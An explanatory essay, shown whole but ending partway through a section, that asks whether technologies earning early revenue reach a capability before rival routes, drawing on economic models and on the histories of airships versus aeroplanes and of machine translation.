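# Do technologies that earn money along the way arrive first?

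## What is being asked, and how early revenue could decide a race

A new technology can take decades to do what its developers intended, and somebody has to pay for the work in the meantime. Early sales sometimes cover part of the bill. Manufacturers sold lithium batteries for camcorders, phones and laptops long before anyone could build one good enough for a family car, and those sales helped to pay for better batteries. The hydrogen fuel cell, a rival way of running a car on electricity, had far fewer customers during its development. The battery car reached ordinary buyers first. This may have been because batteries had other markets, or because they were easier to get right, and the two explanations lead to different advice for research funders.

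The general question is whether earning money early decides which of several rival approaches reaches a goal first. The answer matters to investors and to people who hope that safer or protective technologies will arrive before dangerous ones, an aim usually called differential technological development. People with this aim should look for customers if early revenue decides the order, but otherwise they may do better with grants or something other than money.

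### Terms

A *capability* is what a technology is supposed to do, stated precisely enough that one can say when somebody first did it. A loose definition lets the historian choose the winner. "A car that runs on electricity" dates to the nineteenth century, while "an electric car that matches a petrol car on range and price" dates to more than a century later. The economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, lists the electric motor among the engines that competed for the new automobile in the 1890s. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, use a much stricter definition. Using about 1.74 million catalogue records of electronic components, they treat a capability as one numerical attribute of one type of product, with a stated direction of improvement. They count an advance as substantial only when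 the best products improve by a factor of roughly 1.26 or more. Few historians of technology can meet that standard, but they can at least settle the definition before looking for the winner.

A *route* is one of the competing technical approaches to a capability. An *intermediate payoff* is revenue that a route earns from partial versions or by-products before anyone has reached the capability. A *patron* is a state, charity, parent company or investor that funds a route without needing revenue soon. Some customers are also partly patrons, such as a government that buys early models mainly to keep their maker in business.

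*Transfer* is the share of the work done for early products that also advances the final capability. For example, packing more energy into a laptop battery also helps the electric car, but making the battery's casing thinner probably does not. Knowledge can also pass to other technologies, so one route's sales may end up helping a rival route. In *Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation*, Donald (2023) uses a growth model fitted to patent data to show that how quickly innovation shifts from dirty to clean technology depends partly on these flows.

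### How early revenue could help

The simplest mechanism is reinvestment. A firm with something to sell can spend the proceeds on the next version and need not persuade a bank or a ministry to fund it each year. Filatrella and De Liso (2019), in *Predicting one type of technological motion?*, build a version of this into a model of two firms with rival technologies. Customers choose on performance, so better performance wins a larger market share, and each firm spends on research as long as the extra sales cover the cost. Borrowing costs also play a part. Lenders may consider the established technology safer and charge its maker less, in which case the newcomer pays more for the same research.

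A route with nothing to sell faces the reverse. Kortum (2012), in *Comment on "Diversity and Technological Progress"*, asks "Why don't we have better electric cars by now?" and takes his answer from the paper he is discussing. *Diversity and Technological Progress* (Acemoglu, 2012) compares an innovation that a firm can sell at once with one that will find buyers only after tastes change. The second may be worth a great deal to society, but its inventor has little reason to pursue it, because somebody else will probably have improved on it by the time the buyers appear. Private investors therefore favor technologies with current gains, even when everyone knows that the alternative will matter later. This is probably the closest thing in economic theory to a direct argument that early payoffs decide the order of arrival.

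Makers also learn from production. Unit costs tend to fall as they make more of a product, an effect called learning by doing, and in some industries the fall is regular enough for economists to write it as a formula. Makers learn from a product's use as well. Arthur's example is supersonic aircraft, which improved quickly once actual designs had spent time in the air.

Customers also show developers which kind of performance matters, something developers often guess wrong. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, by Liebowitz and Margolis, gives an example from the history of the home video recorder. In the early 1970s the Japanese firm Matsushita brought out a recorder called the AutoVision, which flopped, and management blamed its thirty-minute tape. When Sony later offered its Betamax format, with a small cassette and one hour of recording, Matsushita insisted on two hours, enough for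 a film, and backed the rival VHS format of its subsidiary JVC. Buyers also preferred the longer recording time. The AutoVision earned almost nothing, so what it contributed to VHS was market knowledge that no laboratory could have supplied.

Finally, people who make their living from a route have reasons to keep it going. *Designing Survival Strategies for Propulsion Innovations* (Aigle, Marz and Scharnhorst, 2009) puts direct employment in the German car industry in 2005 at over 766,000, with some 5.3 million people involved indirectly. Governments resist losing an industry of that size. Business partners behave in a similar way. Makers and distributors of video recorders increasingly backed VHS because they saw others backing it, according to research summarised in *Path Dependence*, a survey of the field by the economic historian Douglas Puffert.

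### How it could hurt, or make no difference

The same stake in continuing is a reason not to change course. Aigle and colleagues found carmakers' research still largely devoted to making the combustion engine cleaner and more efficient. Each improvement was worth having, and each one also made the engine harder to replace. If the capability in question is a car without fossil fuel, the industry's enormous revenue was paying for the wrong route. (Their suggestion for getting out was to start with buses, a small market in which other engines could survive.)

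Revenue can also draw effort toward products that do not lead to the goal at all. Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022) give an example in *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation*. Suppose that in an epidemic a vaccine is worth 10 and a treatment drug 6, and that whichever comes second loses half its value because the first has already dealt with part of the problem. Society should want the vaccine first, since that order yields 10 + 3 = 13, while the reverse yields 6 + 5 = 11. But if the drug is much quicker to develop, a firm with many competitors will pursue the drug, because it cannot count on winning whatever prize remains afterwards. Raising the rewards for everyone makes this worse, because more firms enter and each has even more reason to be quick.

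They then fitted the model to data on drug companies in the first half of 2020, leaving out the large government subsidies for vaccines. In the ideal allocation, 74 percent more firms would have worked on Covid vaccines. Most of that gap exists because a vaccine's maker captures only part of its value to society, but some of it remains even if firms are assumed to capture all of that value. The estimate depends heavily on the model. Still, it covers a case of extremely strong demand, which increased the amount of research but also skewed its direction. *The direction of innovation* (2017), an earlier paper by two of the three, Bryan and Lemus, adds that patents and prizes may fail to correct the problem, because they reward what firms invent without regard to what they could have invented instead.

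Early customers may also fix a design before anyone knows what the final capability requires. Railways are the standard example. The engineer George Stephenson took his gauge, the 4 feet 8½ inches between the rails, from the horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle where he had gained his experience. Puffert reports that engineers have mostly favoured a broader gauge ever since, but that over half of the world's railway routes use Stephenson's because each new line had to connect with its neighbours. Economists call it *lock-in* when a head start makes rivals uncompetitive even though they could have been better.

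And some obstacles do not yield to money. In the model of Filatrella and De Liso, the improvement that a firm gets from spending R on research is

R × γ × exp(−M / (M − P)),

where P is the technology's present performance, M the physical limit on it, and γ the general efficiency of research. Far below the limit, one unit of money buys about 0.37γ of improvement. Halfway to the limit it buys 0.14γ. At nine tenths of the way it buys less than 0.0001γ, and no plausible sales figure makes up for that. The formula is an assumption and nobody measured it, but it describes a familiar situation, in which a profitable technology is close to the best it can ever be and the capability lies beyond.

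The component records are a further hint that commercial activity and technical progress do not always go together. M'Hamdi and Jeong tried to forecast advances in 204 capabilities, first from the past record of the best products alone, then with added data on the whole range of products for sale and on competition between manufacturers. The added data did not improve the forecasts. Progress came in bursts. On average, 79 percent of the improvement in the three years starting with an advance came in the first year. These findings are weak evidence about revenue because the records contain neither prices nor quantities sold, but they do count against the idea that a busy market reliably signals the next advance.

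### A race in numbers

How these forces trade off is easier to see with an invented example. Route A needs 100 units of effort, has nothing to sell, and gets a steady 5 units a year. It takes 20 years. Route B is twice as hard. It needs 200 units and also starts at 5 a year, but its early products bring in revenue, and its budget grows by 20 percent each year. After *n* years B has accumulated

5 × (1.2ⁿ − 1) / 0.2

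units of effort, which comes to 200 when 1.2ⁿ = 9, or after about 12 years. The harder route wins by eight years.

For most of that time, an observer would have expected A to finish first. After seven years, A has done 35 percent of its work and B has done 32 percent. B moves ahead during the eighth year, and by the twelfth year it is spending 37 units a year while A spends 5.

| Conditions | A takes (years) | B takes (years) | First |
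|---|---|---|---|
| B's budget grows 20% a year | 20 | 12 | B |
| B's budget grows 5% a year | 20 | 22.5 | A |
| B's budget grows 6.8% a year | 20 | 20 | Tie |
| 20% growth, and a patron gives A 20 units a year | 5 | 12 | A |
| 20% growth, but only half of B's effort transfers | 20 | 15.5 | B |

Early revenue therefore has to grow at a decent rate to help a route much. A route whose early products sell in a small, flat market gains little from them.

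The patron's row is the most lopsided. With 20 units a year, A finishes in year five, when B has done 37 units out of 200. A little over 8 units a year, about 3 more than A gets anyway, would be enough to bring A level with B. A small amount of early money can make this much difference in this sort of race because the rival's budget is still small. The Breakthrough Institute's *Without Government the Market Fails and Fails Badly* makes the related argument that public support for clean energy can be temporary, because private researchers have their own reasons to work on clean technologies once subsidised research has made them competitive.

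The faster B grows, the less of its effort has to transfer to the goal for it to win. At 20 percent growth, B ties with A if only about a fifth of its effort transfers, and wins if more does. At 10 percent growth, B wins in about 17 years if all of its effort transfers, but if only half does, it takes 23 years and loses.

The least realistic part of the example is its assumption that all effort is interchangeable. If B's last step were a ten-year trial that no budget could shorten, B would finish in year 22, and its growth would not have won it the race.

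### Arthur's model of competing technologies

The 20 percent was an assumption. A model by Arthur gives one reason why a technology with a lead might get further ahead. He worked it out in the 1983 paper, but economists usually cite the 1989 version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*.

Steam and petrol were two of the engines that competed for the early motor car. Suppose half of all buyers prefer steam and half prefer petrol. With the numbers that Puffert adapts from Arthur, when nobody has bought either kind of car, a buyer who prefers steam gets a payoff of 10 from a steam car and 8 from a petrol car, and the figures are reversed for a buyer who prefers petrol. Every ten cars of one kind already on the road add 1 to the payoff from buying that kind, because makers and mechanics have learned from them.

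Buyers arrive one at a time, when their old carriages wear out. An outside observer cannot predict when that will happen, so the order in which steam-lovers and petrol-lovers arrive looks to him like a series of coin tosses. Each buyer chooses whichever type of car is worth more to him at the time and keeps it. At first, everyone follows his own taste, and steam's lead over petrol rises or falls by one with each sale.

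Let *s* be the number of steam cars sold and *p* the number of petrol cars. A petrol-lover gets 8 + *s*/10 from steam and 10 + *p*/10 from petrol, so steam becomes the better buy even for him once *s* − *p* is more than 20. From then on every buyer of either type chooses steam, and each sale widens the gap. A petrol lead of more than 20 has the opposite result. Because the two types of buyer arrive at random, one car's lead is certain to pass 20 eventually, here after somewhat more than 400 sales on average. Which car wins depends on who happened to turn up early, so the observer can work out the odds but can't predict the winner. The odds are even in this case, but if petrol-lovers preferred petrol by 1 instead of 2, steam's chance would rise to about two in three.

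The argument that early revenue could decide a race depends on payoffs rising with adoption. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as engineers use up the good dam sites, and in Arthur's model technologies of that kind end up sharing the market, regardless of the order in which buyers choose. When payoffs rise, a small subsidy can change the outcome while the lead is still fluctuating, but it has no effect after one technology has passed its barrier, because the gap it would have to close keeps growing.

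Arthur also worked through a case closer to the present question, in which all buyers have the same tastes. One technology pays 10 to its first adopter and 1 more with every ten adoptions. The other pays only 4 at first but 3 more with every ten adoptions. From the thirtieth adoption on, the slow starter would be at least as good, and soon much better. But nobody adopts it, because each buyer in turn can get at least 10 from the quick starter and only 4 from the slow one.

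Neither version is strictly about which technology arrives first, since both exist and work from the first day. Applying Arthur's market to a race for a capability again requires the assumption of transfer, that sales of the early product also bring the final capability closer, which may not hold.

### The objection from Liebowitz and Margolis

Arthur's buyers cannot wait and do not look ahead, and nobody owns the technologies. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1995 that real markets are seldom like that. Whoever owns the slow starter, and can see what it will become, has every reason to sell it below cost to the first buyers and recover the money from later ones. Over a hundred adopters the quick starter's payoffs add up to 1,450 and the slow starter's to 1,750, so the owner of the slow starter can afford the larger subsidy. (Liebowitz and Margolis print 2,090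 for the second figure, which does not match the table they reproduce, though the argument works with either.)

They accept that history affects technology in harmless ways, and that people come to regret choices made when nobody could have known better. They doubt that markets often stay with an inferior technology when somebody knew, or could have known, of a better one within reach. In 1995 they found no convincing documented case of this.

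The history of the video recorder supports them. Betamax went on sale in April 1975, and Sony had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS machines reached American shops in the summer of 1977, outsold Betamax within months, and by mid-1979 led by more than two to one. Betamax had shorter tapes, and its early revenue did not save it. The typewriter keyboard, the most famous supposed example of lock-in, is also weaker evidence than it first appeared. The first claims for the rival Dvorak layout rested on dubious experiments, and the estimates that Puffert collects now put its advantage between 2 and 10 percent.

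Britain's railway coal wagons are a harder case for the sceptics. They were small and badly maintained, and collieries owned many of them. By one estimate in Puffert's survey, larger wagons under railway ownership would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent, yet the small ones stayed in use until nationalisation after the Second World War. It is unclear, though, whether the gains would have covered the cost of changing the law on ownership. Puffert replies more broadly that the interesting cases involve poor foresight, where people don't subsidise a slow starter because they don't know that it is one.

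That reply is especially strong for technologies that do not exist yet, where foresight is worst. The objection also addresses a different question. Liebowitz and Margolis ask whether markets make avoidable mistakes, but a race has a winner whether or not anyone made a mistake. Early revenue could decide which technology arrives first in every case they would call efficient. Their work does rule out concluding, just because one route had the money and won, that the other would have been better.

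### What to ask of each case

Four questions help to separate these possibilities in a real history, and the video recorder can serve as a trial run.

Which technology arrived first depends on how the capability is defined. Several machines of the early 1970s could record television at home, so by that definition VHS was a latecomer. If the capability was recording a whole film on one cassette at a price that households would pay, it arrived in the second half of the decade, and the contest was between VHS and Betamax.

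The American firm Ampex showed the first commercially viable video recorder in 1956 and sold such machines to broadcasters for years, having decided that there was no large consumer market. Sony's U-matic of 1971 failed in the home, but schools and industry bought enough to keep the product going. These sales count as intermediate payoffs, and neither company needed a patron.

Lessons from the early products carried over to later ones, including the rival's, so a firm may pay for early products and see another firm use what it learned. Liebowitz and Margolis quote an account in which the tape-loading system that distinguished VHS had already appeared in early U-matic prototypes. Sony also gave Matsushita and JVC the technical details of Betamax before the three companies fell out.

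It is usually hard to tell whether the losing technology would have won with the winner's money. Betamax is a fairly clear exception, since it had the early sales and lost anyway. Arthur thought that steam might have beaten petrol in cars, given equal development, and cited a 1970 NASA study which concluded that a steam car could weigh about the same as a conventional one and cost no more in fuel. Liebowitz and Margolis consider the parallel claim that a century of investment in electric cars would have produced far better batteries. They reply that nobody can prove or disprove it, because nobody knows what the missing research would have found. The best available substitute for that knowledge is to see how far a losing technology got when it did receive serious money at some other time or place, from a patron or a foreign government.

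## Airships and aeroplanes

Airships and aeroplanes were rival routes to powered human flight. An airship floats because it holds a gas lighter than air, while an aeroplane needs wings and forward speed to stay up. Between 1908 and the 1930s, the German public, the army, the navy and several governments paid for more than a hundred large airships. The aeroplane still took over passenger flying despite this funding, whereas nobody knows what a century of research money would have done for the steam car.

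The airship's advantage in revenue over the aeroplane was smaller than its passenger numbers suggest, although it appeared to have the early customers. Balloonists had sold tickets to their ascents since the 1780s, and the German airline DELAG carried passengers by airship from 1910. Aeroplane builders sold almost nothing until 1908, when the US Army ordered a machine from Wilbur and Orville Wright, more than four years after the brothers' first powered flight.

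### What the airships earned

Count Ferdinand von Zeppelin, a retired general, started a company in 1898 with a million marks of private capital. According to *Zeppelin* (Vissering, 1922), an admiring book that draws on information from the firm, the first ship was 128 metres long, had two 16-horsepower motors and flew in July 1900 at little more than 20 km/h. After three flights the money ran out and the Count dissolved the company. He could not start a second ship until 1905, when the King of Württemberg gave him funds and an aluminium manufacturer lent him metal for the frame. In August 1908 a storm tore his fourth ship from its moorings at Echterdingen, near Stuttgart, and it burned. Within a few weeks the German public gave him 6 million marks, about $1.5 million, to carry on.

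Alfred Colsman, the Zeppelin company's general manager, set up the airline DELAG in 1909, partly so that the firm would have a buyer for its ships while army orders were uncertain, according to *DELAG*, a history of the airline. An aviation museum's article, also called *DELAG*, reports that the cities of Frankfurt and Düsseldorf contributed 2.6 million of its 3 million marks. The first ship crashed in a forest in June 1910 with a party of journalists on board, and a gust smashed the second against the roof of its hangar. Later ships did better, and by the outbreak of war the airline had carried over 34,000 people. Most of them flew free, as publicity, and only 10,197 paid. At the 1911 price of 200 marks a trip, the paying passengers would have brought in about 2 million marks over five seasons, a third of what the public had donated in 1908. The airline never managed to run a regular service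 between cities before the war.

Colsman later wrote that he had founded DELAG in the "erroneous belief" that air transport could make a profit. Köster (2008) quotes him and largely agrees in *Zeppelin*, a study of the company's finances after the First World War.

The passenger flights helped to attract a richer customer, the military. DELAG trained most of Germany's airship crews, and by Vissering's account the army was so impressed by one DELAG ship's flight from Baden-Baden to Vienna that it bought three more of the same type. Of the 115 Zeppelins built by 1919, 103 went to the army or navy and only nine carried passengers commercially. Wartime orders paid for quick progress. Top speed rose from 75 to 130 km/h in four years, and the share of a ship's lift available for useful load rose from 37 percent in 1915 to about 60 percent in 1918. Airships therefore earned a little from passengers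 along the way, but the flights were mainly useful for advertising the ships to patrons.

### Langley and the Wrights

Most people who experimented with winged aircraft funded the work themselves. Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer whose firm made boilers and engines, built sixteen gliders from 1891 and flew some of them more than 750 feet. He sold a few copies to other enthusiasts, about as close as the aeroplane came to an early product. In 1896 his glider stalled and he fell fifty feet to his death.

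Samuel Langley, an astronomer and the head of the Smithsonian Institution in Washington, relied on a patron to fund his aeroplane. In 1896 he had flown an unmanned steam-driven model for three quarters of a mile, and in 1898 the War Department agreed to give him $50,000 for a version that could carry a man. (The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *The Aerodrome* puts it at $51,000.) When that ran out he drew on Smithsonian funds, and *Rebuilding a Reputation* gives the total as $73,000. His assistant, Charles Manly, tried to take off from a houseboat on the Potomac on 7 October and 8 December 1903, and both times the machine went straight into the river. The free-market think tank FEE quotes the War Department's conclusion that a useful aircraft would still take years of work by experts and thousands of dollars more.

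Nine days after Manly crashed into the water for the second time, the Wrights made four powered flights at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. The longest covered 852 feet in 59 seconds. According to the National Park Service's *Wilbur and Orville*, Orville later estimated that inventing the aeroplane had cost about $1,000. The money came from the brothers' bicycle shop in Dayton, Ohio.

The estimate is somewhat low, because Orville did not count the brothers' own time. It probably also leaves out most of the wages of Charles Taylor, their mechanic, who built the engine between bicycle repairs and earned $18 a week, or over $900 a year. Even if the true cost was several times higher, Langley spent far more.

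The Wright brothers funded their aeroplane work with profits from their bicycle shop. These profits do not count as an intermediate payoff, because the bicycles were not an early stage of the aeroplane. The shop kept the brothers busy for twelve to fourteen hours a day in spring, so in 1900 they could not leave for Kitty Hawk until September. In 1901, with Taylor minding the shop, they left in July. A little more money would therefore have saved them some time, but other things also delayed them, including a quarrel in their father's church that took up much of Wilbur's spare time early in 1902.

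### Why so little was enough

The shop's ledger for June 1899 records $5.50 "for books on flying", according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Experiments of 1899*. Wilbur concluded from his reading that other people had made a fair start on wings and engines but had neglected control. The National Park Service's *What Dreams We Have* describes his reasoning in detail. An aeroplane turns about three axes. Its nose can rise or fall (pitch) or swing left or right (yaw), and one wing can drop below the other (roll). Earlier designers had proposed an elevator for pitch and a rudder for yaw, but for roll most of them hoped to find a shape that would right itself. Wilbur instead proposed twisting the wings so that one side lifted more than the other, and he tested this in the summer of 1899 on a kite with a five-foot span.

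Kites and gliders are a cheap way to test a control system before anybody has an engine. The Wrights also used what they learned from each glider to design the next, which few of their predecessors had done. The 1900 glider responded to its controls but had too little lift. They had calculated that it would carry a man in a wind of 21 miles per hour with the wings tilted at 3 degrees, but it needed over 25 miles per hour and almost 20 degrees. The 1901 glider was much bigger but still disappointing, and when Wilbur tried to turn it, it reversed direction halfway through.

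They had calculated lift with a standard formula,

L = k × S × V² × C,

where S is the wing area, V the speed of the air, C a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle, and k a constant for the pressure of air. Engineers had used 0.005 for k since the eighteenth century. From their own glides and Weather Bureau figures, the Wrights worked out that it should be about 0.0033. The old value overstated lift by half. Because lift rises with the square of speed, a glider designed with the old value needs √(0.005/0.0033), or about 1.23 times, the expected wind, which turns 21 miles per hour into 26. That matches the wind they had needed in 1900. It doesn't explain the steep angle, so they had to check C as well.

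The Wright brothers built a wind tunnel in the autumn of 1901 to test wing shapes. It was a box six feet long with a fan at one end, and they made the balances inside it from bicycle spokes and old hacksaw blades. In about three weeks they tested 38 model wings. At their usual rate of one glider a year, testing the same shapes at full size would have taken 38 years.

The 1902 glider used the new figures and made between 700 and 1,000 glides. That season the brothers connected a movable rudder to the wing-twisting wires, which let the pilot control the machine in all three axes. By March 1903, nine months before the powered flights, they considered the invention complete and applied for a patent on this system, leaving the engine out of the application.

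Langley worked in the opposite order. He believed he only had to enlarge his model of 1896, which had flown without a pilot, and he needed a powerful engine to do it. Smithsonian Magazine's *Langley’s Feat—and Folly* describes how Manly, using new grants, raised the engine's output from 18 horsepower in March 1901 to 52 in March 1903, at a weight of only 120 pounds. The Wrights were looking for 8 or 9 horsepower from 180 pounds. Langley's engine produced roughly nine times as much power per pound, so money clearly sped up engine development. Langley blamed the first failure on the launching gear, perhaps correctly. But even after a clean launch, Manly would have had to control a large machine that nobody had practised flying.

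Wilbur had noticed another reason why progress might be cheap. He wrote to his father in 1900 that flight was almost the only great problem that crowds of investigators had not already taken to the point where further progress was very difficult. In a field like that, a good idea can matter more than a big budget. The Wrights are therefore a poor guide to technologies in which every experiment is expensive.

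### An engine from the motor trade

Wilbur expected the car makers, who were working hard on lighter and stronger engines, to have a suitable one by the time he needed it, so he didn't plan to invent his own. He was nearly right. No manufacturer offered him what he wanted, but by the winter of 1902 Taylor, who had never built a car engine, could build a suitable engine with a lathe and a drill press. It ran in February 1903, broke the next day, and was running again by May.

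Vissering reports that the Daimler engines available to the Zeppelin company weighed 25.7 kilograms per horsepower in 1899 and only 4 in 1905. Early motorists helped to pay for that improvement, which benefited both routes to flight, much as computer chips benefit both brain emulation and machine learning. It helped aeroplanes more, though they had no revenue of their own, because an aeroplane can't leave the ground with a poor engine. Airships can fly with one, and the French engineer Henri Giffard flew an airship with a 3-horsepower steam engine in 1852.

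### From the first flight to the DC-3

By late 1905 the Wrights had a machine that could stay up for more than half an hour. They stopped flying for over two years while they looked for a buyer, because they feared that rivals who saw the machine would copy it. In this case the lack of a sale slowed the development of aeroplanes, or at least of the best one. The army contract of February 1908 was worth $25,000, and that summer the German public gave Count Zeppelin about sixty times as much.

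During the First World War, the warring states bought aeroplanes by the tens of thousands, and these orders, more than civilian sales, paid for stronger engines and airframes. The German forces bought both airships and aeroplanes and could compare them. Aeroplanes firing incendiary bullets forced the hydrogen-filled Zeppelins to fly ever higher, and the German state eventually stopped buying airships. In this case, aeroplanes attracted money because they performed better, and the money then paid for further improvements.

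Physics also limited the airship's speed. The power an airship needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed. The last wartime Zeppelins needed 1,820 horsepower to fly at about 130 km/h and could carry 43 tonnes. Doubling their speed would have taken some 14,500 horsepower. With the engines of 1918, that would have meant 19 more tonnes of machinery and nearly 3 tonnes of fuel an hour, leaving enough lift to carry fuel for about eight hours, with no passengers or crew. That was not enough to cross the Atlantic. More revenue could have paid for larger airships, but it could hardly have made them as fast as aeroplanes.

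After the war DELAG at last had a ship good enough for a regular service. The *Bodensee* flew between Friedrichshafen and Berlin from August 1919. Köster reports that the company had to put in 500,000 gold marks to cover the running costs. Then the Allies confiscated the ship, and until 1926 they barred Germany from building large ones. So politics also hurt the airship's prospects, and its defenders can reasonably say it never had a fair commercial trial in the 1920s.

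German aeroplanes were not covering their costs either. The aircraft designer Claude Dornier, whose firm belonged to the Zeppelin group, made little or no profit and relied on subsidies. He recalled meeting Hugo Eckener, the head of the airship business, in the waiting room of the transport ministry, where both had come to ask for money.

In the United States the Post Office acted as patron. It had flown mail with its own pilots since 1918, and an act of 1925 allowed it to hire private carriers instead. The contracts gave young airlines a steady income when few people would buy a ticket, and the airlines used it to order better aeroplanes. The best known was the Douglas DC-3, which entered service in 1936 with 21 seats. C. R. Smith, the head of American Airlines, called it the first aeroplane that could make money just by carrying passengers. The DC-3 also drew on government research and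 engines developed for the navy, so the airlines did not pay for all of the progress. Revenue probably did determine how fast aeroplanes improved between 1925 and 1936, but the Wrights had flown without any more than two decades earlier.

### Which came first

Historians usually credit the Wrights with the first controlled, sustained, powered flight in a heavier-than-air machine. The heavier-than-air condition excludes airships, the rival route to flight, but other definitions include both airships and aeroplanes.

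| Capability | Airship | Aeroplane | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry a person under power | 1852 | 1903 | Airship |
| Run an airline with paying passengers | 1910 | 1914 | Airship |
| Run a regular passenger service across the Atlantic | 1931 | 1939 | Airship |
| Cover the cost of an airline from fares | Never | About 1936 | Aeroplane |

The dates in the first row depend on how much control a flight must have to count. Giffard could steer only in light winds. Clément Ader hopped 185 feet in a steam-powered aeroplane in 1890, thirteen years before the Wrights, but could not control it at all.

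The airship did best against the aeroplane on Atlantic routes. The *Graf Zeppelin* carried paying passengers to the United States in October 1928 and began scheduled flights to South America in 1931, while the first regular aeroplane service for passengers across the ocean, flown by Pan American's flying boats, opened in 1939. But fares from the airship's early start in passenger flying had not paid for the *Graf Zeppelin*. In 1925 Eckener appealed to the public for 6 million marks and, after nearly a hundred speeches, raised just over 2 million. The German state added about 2 million. An Atlantic crossing took the airship 110 hours, against 124 for the liner *Mauretania*, which had more room and let its passengers smoke. In 1929 Colsman estimated that a profitable airship line would need 70 million marks in starting capital, for six ships and nine hangars, and no investor provided it.

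## Machine translation from hand-written rules to language models

Airships carried paying passengers before aeroplanes did, but aeroplanes still replaced them. Machine translation followed a similar course over a longer period. Programs based on hand-written rules had steady customers from about 1970. In 2006 Google began replacing them with a statistical method that had developed without steady customers, and ten years later it replaced that method with neural networks. General language models, which were not built mainly for translation, now lead most comparisons.

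### A demonstration and a funding cut

On 7 January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. It had a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules, and the organisers had picked sentences to fit them. The story ran in newspapers across the United States. Over the next decade the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency paid for research on machine translation, mainly because they wanted to read Soviet science.

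In 1964 the three agencies set up a committee to review the field. The publication of its report, ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966), is still the best-known event in the history of machine translation, and Hutchins (1996) reviews the report's contents in *ALPAC*. Much of the argument was about cost. Translators were not scarce, since one government service had 4,000 on contract and used about 300 a month. An American scientist could learn to read Russian papers in 200 hours or less. The Air Force's translation program took 109 days to deliver a document, mostly because people had to correct and reproduce the output, while outside contractors took at least 65. Raw machine output took about twice as long to read as a good human translation, so a human translator was cheaper for any document with more than twenty readers. The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful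 machine translation".

ALPAC put past spending at $20 million. Hutchins thinks $12–13 million is closer, because the total included computer equipment and some unrelated linguistics. After the report, substantial American funding stopped for about twenty years. Hutchins accepts that the translations were poor, but faults the committee for considering only what American agencies needed translated from Russian and ignoring commerce. One of the report's four samples of bad output probably came from AUTOTRAN, a program by Peter Toma, who had left the Georgetown project in 1962. Toma developed it into SYSTRAN, which some people later considered the best translation program in the world.

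### Rules that found customers

To translate the French sentence *Le chien a mangé mes devoirs* ("The dog ate my homework"), a rule-based program first looks up each word in a dictionary that lists possible translations and parts of speech. Grammar rules then identify *a mangé*, literally "has eaten", as a single past-tense verb and translate it as "ate", which is more natural in English. *Devoirs* can mean "homework" or "duties", so somebody must write a rule for choosing between them, or the program may produce "The dog ate my duties". Further rules put the words in English order and add the right endings. Every pair of languages needs its own dictionaries and many of its own rules, and a new rule can cause errors in sentences that the program previously translated well.

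Many readers could tolerate the mistakes. The US Air Force adopted SYSTRAN for Russian in 1970, and the European Commission bought an English–French version in 1976. They used it to find out roughly what a document was about, or to give translators a first draft. In 1997 the search engine AltaVista put SYSTRAN on the web as a free service called Babel Fish, and Google later used SYSTRAN too.

In 1965 Canada's government took on a harder task, committing $1.6 million over five years to automate the translation of official documents such as Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, according to Christine Mitchell's history in The Walrus. A team in Montreal grew to more than 25 linguists, lexicographers and programmers, who wrote grammars and dictionaries. When the government closed the project in 1981, the team had not translated any Hansard.

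Its one success was METEO, a program for translating weather bulletins, which the Canadian weather service used from the late 1970s until 2001. Bulletins have a small vocabulary and short, repetitive sentences, so a manageable set of rules can cover nearly all of them. METEO was useful every day to a satisfied customer, but rules written for weather bulletins were of little help in translating a parliamentary debate, so very little of the work transferred to the original goal.

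The Canadian government had also paid for a rival team in Saskatchewan, where the mathematician Kathleen Booth based translation on how often words occur in a given order. In 1972 her group was the only one that could show a working program. It produced rough drafts, but the government's translators wanted polished French, and the government soon cut the team's funding, which shows that patrons can back the wrong approach as easily as markets can.

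### IBM's statistical method

A speech recognition group at IBM developed the statistical method that eventually succeeded. In *Twenty Years of Bitext*, Brown and Mercer (2013) recall that a colleague, John Cocke, learned from a stranger on a plane that Canada kept Hansard, its parliamentary record, in computer-readable form in English and French. IBM acquired the text and at first used only the English half, to improve speech recognition and a spelling corrector. The group tried out translation while their manager, Fred Jelinek, was on holiday at Cape Cod, and told him by telephone that everything was on schedule. He was as excited as they were when he came back.

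They borrowed the mathematics from speech recognition. The program treats a French sentence *f* as an English sentence that somebody has garbled, and looks for the English sentence *e* with the highest value of

P(e) × P(f | e).

The first term, the language model, is the probability that somebody would write *e* in English, and it keeps the output grammatical. The second, the translation model, is the probability that *e* would be translated into French as *f*, and it keeps the output faithful to *f*.

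*The Candide System for Machine Translation* (Berger, Brown and colleagues, 1994) describes how IBM's program, Candide, estimated the two terms. The basic language model predicted each English word from the two words before it. The team trained the translation model on 2.2 million pairs of sentences, mostly from Hansard. The program started by treating every French word as an equally likely translation of every English word. Because *chien* tends to appear when the English sentence contains "dog", the program raised the probability of that pairing. It then used the new probabilities to guess again which words belonged together, and repeated the process. Later stages allowed words to move, disappear or become several words, as when "ate" becomes *a mangé*. The whole calculation took about ten days on fifteen workstations.

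Suppose that training has given *devoirs* a probability of 0.3 as the French for "duties" and 0.2 as the French for "homework". With only these probabilities, the system would produce "the dog ate my duties". But suppose also that English writers use "homework" a hundred times as often as "duties" after the words "ate my". The relative scores are then 0.2 × 100 = 20 for "homework" and 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 for "duties", so the system produces "homework" without a hand-written rule about dogs or schools.

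The method needs a lot of text. Candide's English text contained 75 million different three-word sequences, and 54 million occurred only once, so the program often had to use pairs and single words instead. In the 1970s the IBM group had paid typists to copy children's books. Later it obtained news reports, the Federal Register and 100 million words of legal depositions that IBM had typed up for its defense in an antitrust suit.

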